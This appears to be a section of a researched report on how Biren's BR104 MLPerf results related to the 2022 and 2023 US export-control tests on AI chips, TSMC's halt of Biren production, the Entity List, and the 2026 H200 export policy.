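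A company's absence from MLPerf doesn't mean that its chips are slow. Most AI chip companies stayed away even before the export restrictions, which the analyst Karl Freund put down to the cost of taking part and the small return (Russell, 2022, *Nvidia Dominates MLPerf Inference, Qualcomm also Shines, Where's Everybody Else?*). Biren, which also lost its supply from TSMC, was still developing chips in July 2026, when it showed an optical networking system for its upcoming BR2xx boards (Caixin Global, 2026, *Biren unveils 1024 GPU optical super node architecture*).

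The benchmark now also includes Chinese AI models. Version 6.0 added a test based on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and a version of the existing DeepSeek-R1 test that requires faster responses. Nvidia was the only chip vendor to enter all of that round's new tests, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*.

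## How the results were read against US export controls

On 26 August 2022, before MLCommons published the BR104's scores, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 31 August in a filing that Mejia quotes in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The requirement also applied to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips.

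The government did this without publishing a rule. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, can impose a license requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, though it rarely does. Nvidia's rival AMD received a similar notice, but neither notice applied to Biren.

Nvidia warned that about $400 million of sales that quarter were at risk. This was roughly a tenth of its data center revenue in the previous quarter, going by the figures in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022). On 1 September, the company said the US government would let it continue developing the H100 in China, support its American A100 customers until 1 March 2023 and ship orders through Hong Kong until 1 September 2023. These permissions did not cover sales to Chinese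 customers, and Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 12% that day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia Tumbles After New US Rule Threatens Chip Exports to China* (2022).

The MLPerf results came out on 8 September. According to Peddie's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions*, Biren said in a statement the next day that MLPerf had proved the BR104 faster than the A100. On 7 October, BIS released a general rule on advanced chips, and later that month Bloomberg reported that TSMC had stopped making them for Biren.

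### The October test

The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), required a license to send a chip to China if the chip met two conditions:

- Its links to other chips can carry at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), counting both directions and all inputs and outputs. Links to ordinary working memory don't count.
- Its peak speed in TOPS, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, is at least 4,800.

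Multiplying TOPS by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits, and the format with the highest product counts. Speeds that depend on sparsity don't count, which matters for a company like Moffett, whose chips rely on it.

The table applies the test to the A100 and Biren's chips. Biren's link speeds come from SemiAnalysis' *How China’s Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*. They combine BLink, Biren's own connection between accelerators, with CXL, which connects the chip to its host server.

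| Chip | Peak INT8 speed (TOPS) | Compute score (limit 4,800) | Links in GB/s (limit 600) | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | At least 600 | Yes |
| BR100, as announced | 2,048 | 16,384 | 512 + 128 = 640 | Yes |
| BR100, as later revised | 2,048 | 16,384 | 448 + 128 = 576 | Disputed |
| BR104 | 1,024 | 8,192 | 256 + 128 = 384 | Disputed |

The rule does not use MLPerf scores. It uses a chip's theoretical maximum performance, with every part working at once, and assumes this to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure". A chip's legal status is therefore the same whether its software lets it reach a tenth of that maximum or nine tenths. The BR104's figures in the table would be the same if Biren had scored half as well in September or had not entered.

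The benchmark also barely tested the first condition, link speed. Fast links matter most when many chips work together on one job, such as training a large model, but Biren's cards exchanged little data in the offline tests.

### Were Biren's chips covered?

The BR104 was well over the compute limit, so whether the export controls applied depended on the bandwidth of its links. Its active links total 384 GB/s, which seemed to keep it under the bandwidth limit. Each Biren die also has a third connection, rated at 896 GB/s, which joins the two dies in the BR100. The BR104 has only one die, so this connection is inactive, but its circuits are still on the silicon. Counting it would bring the total to 1,280 GB/s, more than twice the limit.

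The rule covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. A literal reading helps Biren, because a link that isn't connected to a second die carries no data, and a software update can't add that die to the package.

SemiAnalysis argued for restricting the BR104 anyway. It noted that the rule gave no guidance on disabled parts of a chip, and that the US government couldn't check whether Biren had disabled them permanently. It also thought that Chinese packaging firms could use pre-2010 equipment to take BR104s apart and rebuild the dies into BR100s. These are good reasons to change the rule, but they don't show that the existing rule covered the BR104.

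A better legal argument concerns whether the limits apply to each die or to the finished package. SemiAnalysis pointed out that the rule didn't specify. If they apply to each die, the 896 GB/s link is an ordinary connection to another chip, and both Biren products exceed the limit. SemiAnalysis also found no guidance on wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies, but a note in the rule applies the same limits to wafers, finished or not, once the function of their chips is settled. Because the dies on a wafer haven't been packaged yet, the note arguably favors applying the limits to each die.

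The BR100 as announced exceeded both limits under any interpretation of the rule. According to SemiAnalysis, Biren responded by reducing the number of BLink connections in the chip's specifications from eight to seven, which lowered the total bandwidth to 576 GB/s. Before the rule came out, a Biren employee had told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight.

Biren had good reason to slow the links rather than reduce compute. Getting under the link limit took a tenth off the BR100's stated transfer speed, while getting under the compute limit would have taken more than 70% off its peak performance. Nvidia soon slowed the links too in the A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market, from 600 GB/s to 400 GB/s.

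The revised BR100 had a weaker case than the BR104 for falling outside the export controls. If software could turn the eighth connection back on, the chip was still "programmable to have" 640 GB/s. The rule also uses the highest figure the manufacturer claims, and Biren had already published the 640 GB/s figure.

### TSMC stops production

Biren's chips were made in Taiwan, but US export law could still cover them through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with certain American technology or software. At a briefing on the October rule, the Commerce Department official for export administration said it would cover foreign-made chips and Chinese designs that met the limits (Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). Most license applications would face a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would normally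 refuse them.

The news reports that followed contradicted each other. On 21 October, Bloomberg reported that Biren had concluded its chips fell outside the restrictions. eeNews Europe's *Report TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions confusion* mentions a report that TSMC had reached the same conclusion. Then an unnamed source told Bloomberg that TSMC had reached no conclusion and had suspended production in the meantime, a story carried in Data Center Knowledge's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022).

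The same source connected TSMC's decision with public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100. This is the best evidence that the benchmark had any practical effect on Biren, but it is fairly weak because it comes from one anonymous person, and the public information could just as well have been Biren's claims at the chip's launch in August. TSMC said only that it complied with all relevant rules, and the Commerce Department declined to discuss individual companies.

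TSMC had good reason to be careful even if it thought Biren was probably right. Lowenstein Sandler notes that in July of that year, a US appeals court had confirmed that a company can be liable for an export violation it didn't know about. Companies also complained to BIS that the October rule was so complex that some businesses would "over-comply" and block legitimate trade. BIS rejected the claim that only a few experts could understand the rule, but it promised to simplify the calculations.

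### Comments in September

On 1 September, a week before the results, it seemed likely that Chinese companies would have to make do with worse chips. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thought they might have to buy older generations and that this would slow their progress (McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*). According to an article that month on the website of CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, the search company Baidu could lose its early lead in self-driving taxis without Nvidia's hardware.

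The BR104's scores gave people a reason to doubt this. If a Chinese card could outperform the A100, a ban on the A100 might do China little harm. ServeTheHome placed Biren's system between the A100 and the H100 and called that "quite amazing" for a company's first GPU design. A commenter on its earlier article about the BR100 predicted that the restrictions would make Biren's architecture more prominent within China, to the detriment of Nvidia and AMD. Some Nvidia employees also seem to have taken Biren seriously, and one told SemiAnalysis that it threatened Nvidia's lead in AI training more than Intel or AMD did.

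Even in September, there was reason to read the results cautiously. Biren had no MLPerf training results, and the US government's later justification for the October rule concerned supercomputers and military AI as much as everyday inference. Customers also couldn't yet buy Biren's chip in quantity, which limited its value as a substitute.

### Comments after the October rule

Once the rule was out, it was clear that the Chinese substitute for the A100 depended on a factory that US law could restrict. The MLPerf scores had shown only that a Chinese company could design a competitor to the A100, and SemiAnalysis wrote that no plant in China could yet manufacture such an advanced AI chip.

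This reading was partly hindsight. Biren had said publicly by September that TSMC made the chip, but the August notices applied only to American companies, and readers of the MLPerf results had no particular reason to expect a rule covering Chinese designs made in Taiwan.

The dependence also weakened an argument that might have helped Nvidia. Kendler said that BIS would consider foreign availability when it reviewed license applications, meaning whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The BR104 was such a product on paper, but once TSMC stopped making it, Nvidia could hardly argue that Chinese customers would buy from Biren instead.

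Peddie, who runs a graphics-chip research firm, focused on Biren's publicity. He called its statement of 9 September "strange" and a tactical and strategic mistake, coming less than two weeks after the US had ordered Nvidia and AMD to stop exporting comparable chips. He has a point if TSMC's decision was a response to public claims about the A100, because Biren might then have kept its supplier a little longer by saying less.

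I doubt the statement made much difference, though. Biren had submitted its results before the US notice, so the scores were going to appear with or without a press release, and it had been claiming to beat the A100 since the launch. The legally relevant figures were in its product specifications, and TSMC would have known those from making the chip.

SemiAnalysis was most critical of the rule itself, which it compared to Swiss cheese. Besides the unclear treatment of dies and disabled links, it objected that Biren's peak figures assumed a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, which a company can easily change. The table above suggests a further problem, since the A100 was only 4% over the compute limit. Nvidia could have slowed the chip by that much, left its links unchanged and sold it in China, because the test would no longer have covered it.

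One can defend the two-part test as an attempt to catch supercomputer chips while sparing ordinary graphics cards, which are fast but have slower links. Kendler described the aim as restricting only the most advanced chips. But a buyer may be able to make up for somewhat slower links with more chips or better software, in which case slowing the links avoids the rule altogether with only a modest loss.

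### The 2023 rule and the Entity List

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security largely accepted this criticism. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, replaced the two-part test. Export Compliance Daily quotes the agency as saying that chips below the 2022 limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

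The new test dropped the condition on links. A compute score of 4,800 or more was now enough, so the BR104, at 8,192, was covered however anyone counted its connections. BIS also added a measure called performance density, the compute score divided by the area of the silicon in square millimeters. Chips with a high density faced restrictions from a score of 1,600. Without the density limit, a company could have split one fast processor into several small dies, each under the compute limit, and combined them in one package. DIGITIMES said the density limit was aimed at this chiplet approach, which Biren had used for the BR100.

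ServeTheHome understood Biren's die to be 477 square millimeters, which gives the BR104 a performance density of about 17, well above the strictest threshold of 5.92. To escape the new limits completely, Biren would have had to slow the same die to about a fifth of its rated speed. The rule also covered Nvidia's A800 and the faster H800, so their reduced link speeds no longer kept them outside the controls.

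By then, the technical limits no longer mattered for Biren. On 17 October 2023, the US added 13 Chinese entities to its Entity List, a register of organizations it considers a security risk. Seven of them had Biren in their names, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023). The stated reason was their work on advanced chips that could support weapons development and surveillance. The notice doesn't mention any particular product or test result.

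The listing requires a license for anything subject to US export rules, again with a presumption of denial, and it extends to certain foreign-made goods. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that a foundry making chips for a listed company needs a US license before sending them, so Biren could no longer avoid the restrictions by removing a link.

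### Biren since the listing

Biren survived and listed its shares in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026. In July it sought another $900 million, as Cao reports in *China's Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia* (2026), and planned to spend 60% of the new money on launching and mass-producing its next generation of GPUs. The optical system it showed the same month can connect more than 1,000 processor cards, according to Cao's *Chinese chip start-up Biren bets on light-based 'supernodes' to match Nvidia* (2026). Connecting many cards makes sense for a company that can't use the most advanced factories, and it makes chip-to-chip links more important than they were in Biren's MLPerf entry.

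Blackwood's *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%* (September 2026) reported that the company's revenue had grown about 20-fold in a year. Growth that large usually implies a very low starting point. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* attributed the growth to US export controls, because Nvidia and AMD had left the market.

That is probably right about 2026, but in earlier years Biren lost its manufacturer because of the same controls, which disrupted its supply well before its sales benefited. China's own limits on imports of Nvidia chips have also helped the company since.

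### Selling H100-class chips to China in 2026

The US has since relaxed its policy on the chips it restricted in 2022. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed some applications to export to China case by case instead of presuming a refusal. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the upper limit at a compute score of 21,000, more than four times the A100's, and requires memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip that qualifies. The H100 also qualifies, because the H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory.

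Under these conditions, exporters must show that American customers won't have to wait for their orders, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of those to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also check chip samples before export. In 2022, BIS relied on the manufacturer's brochure, and SemiAnalysis complained that nobody could verify a disabled link. The laboratory now measures the compute score, the memory and the links. These are all hardware specifications, and the conditions don't require an MLPerf result.

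In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had so far been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China under this policy, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

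Part of the delay came from Beijing, which was approving imports case by case. The internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries only in August. Each had a US license understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those had to stay outside mainland China, according to James in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). James thought it was already too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had taken over the market.

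On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company would stop selling the H200 in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that the US had issued new export rules the day before. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Harvey Jones, a longtime Nvidia director, attributing major changes in the company's market to "national security dynamics".
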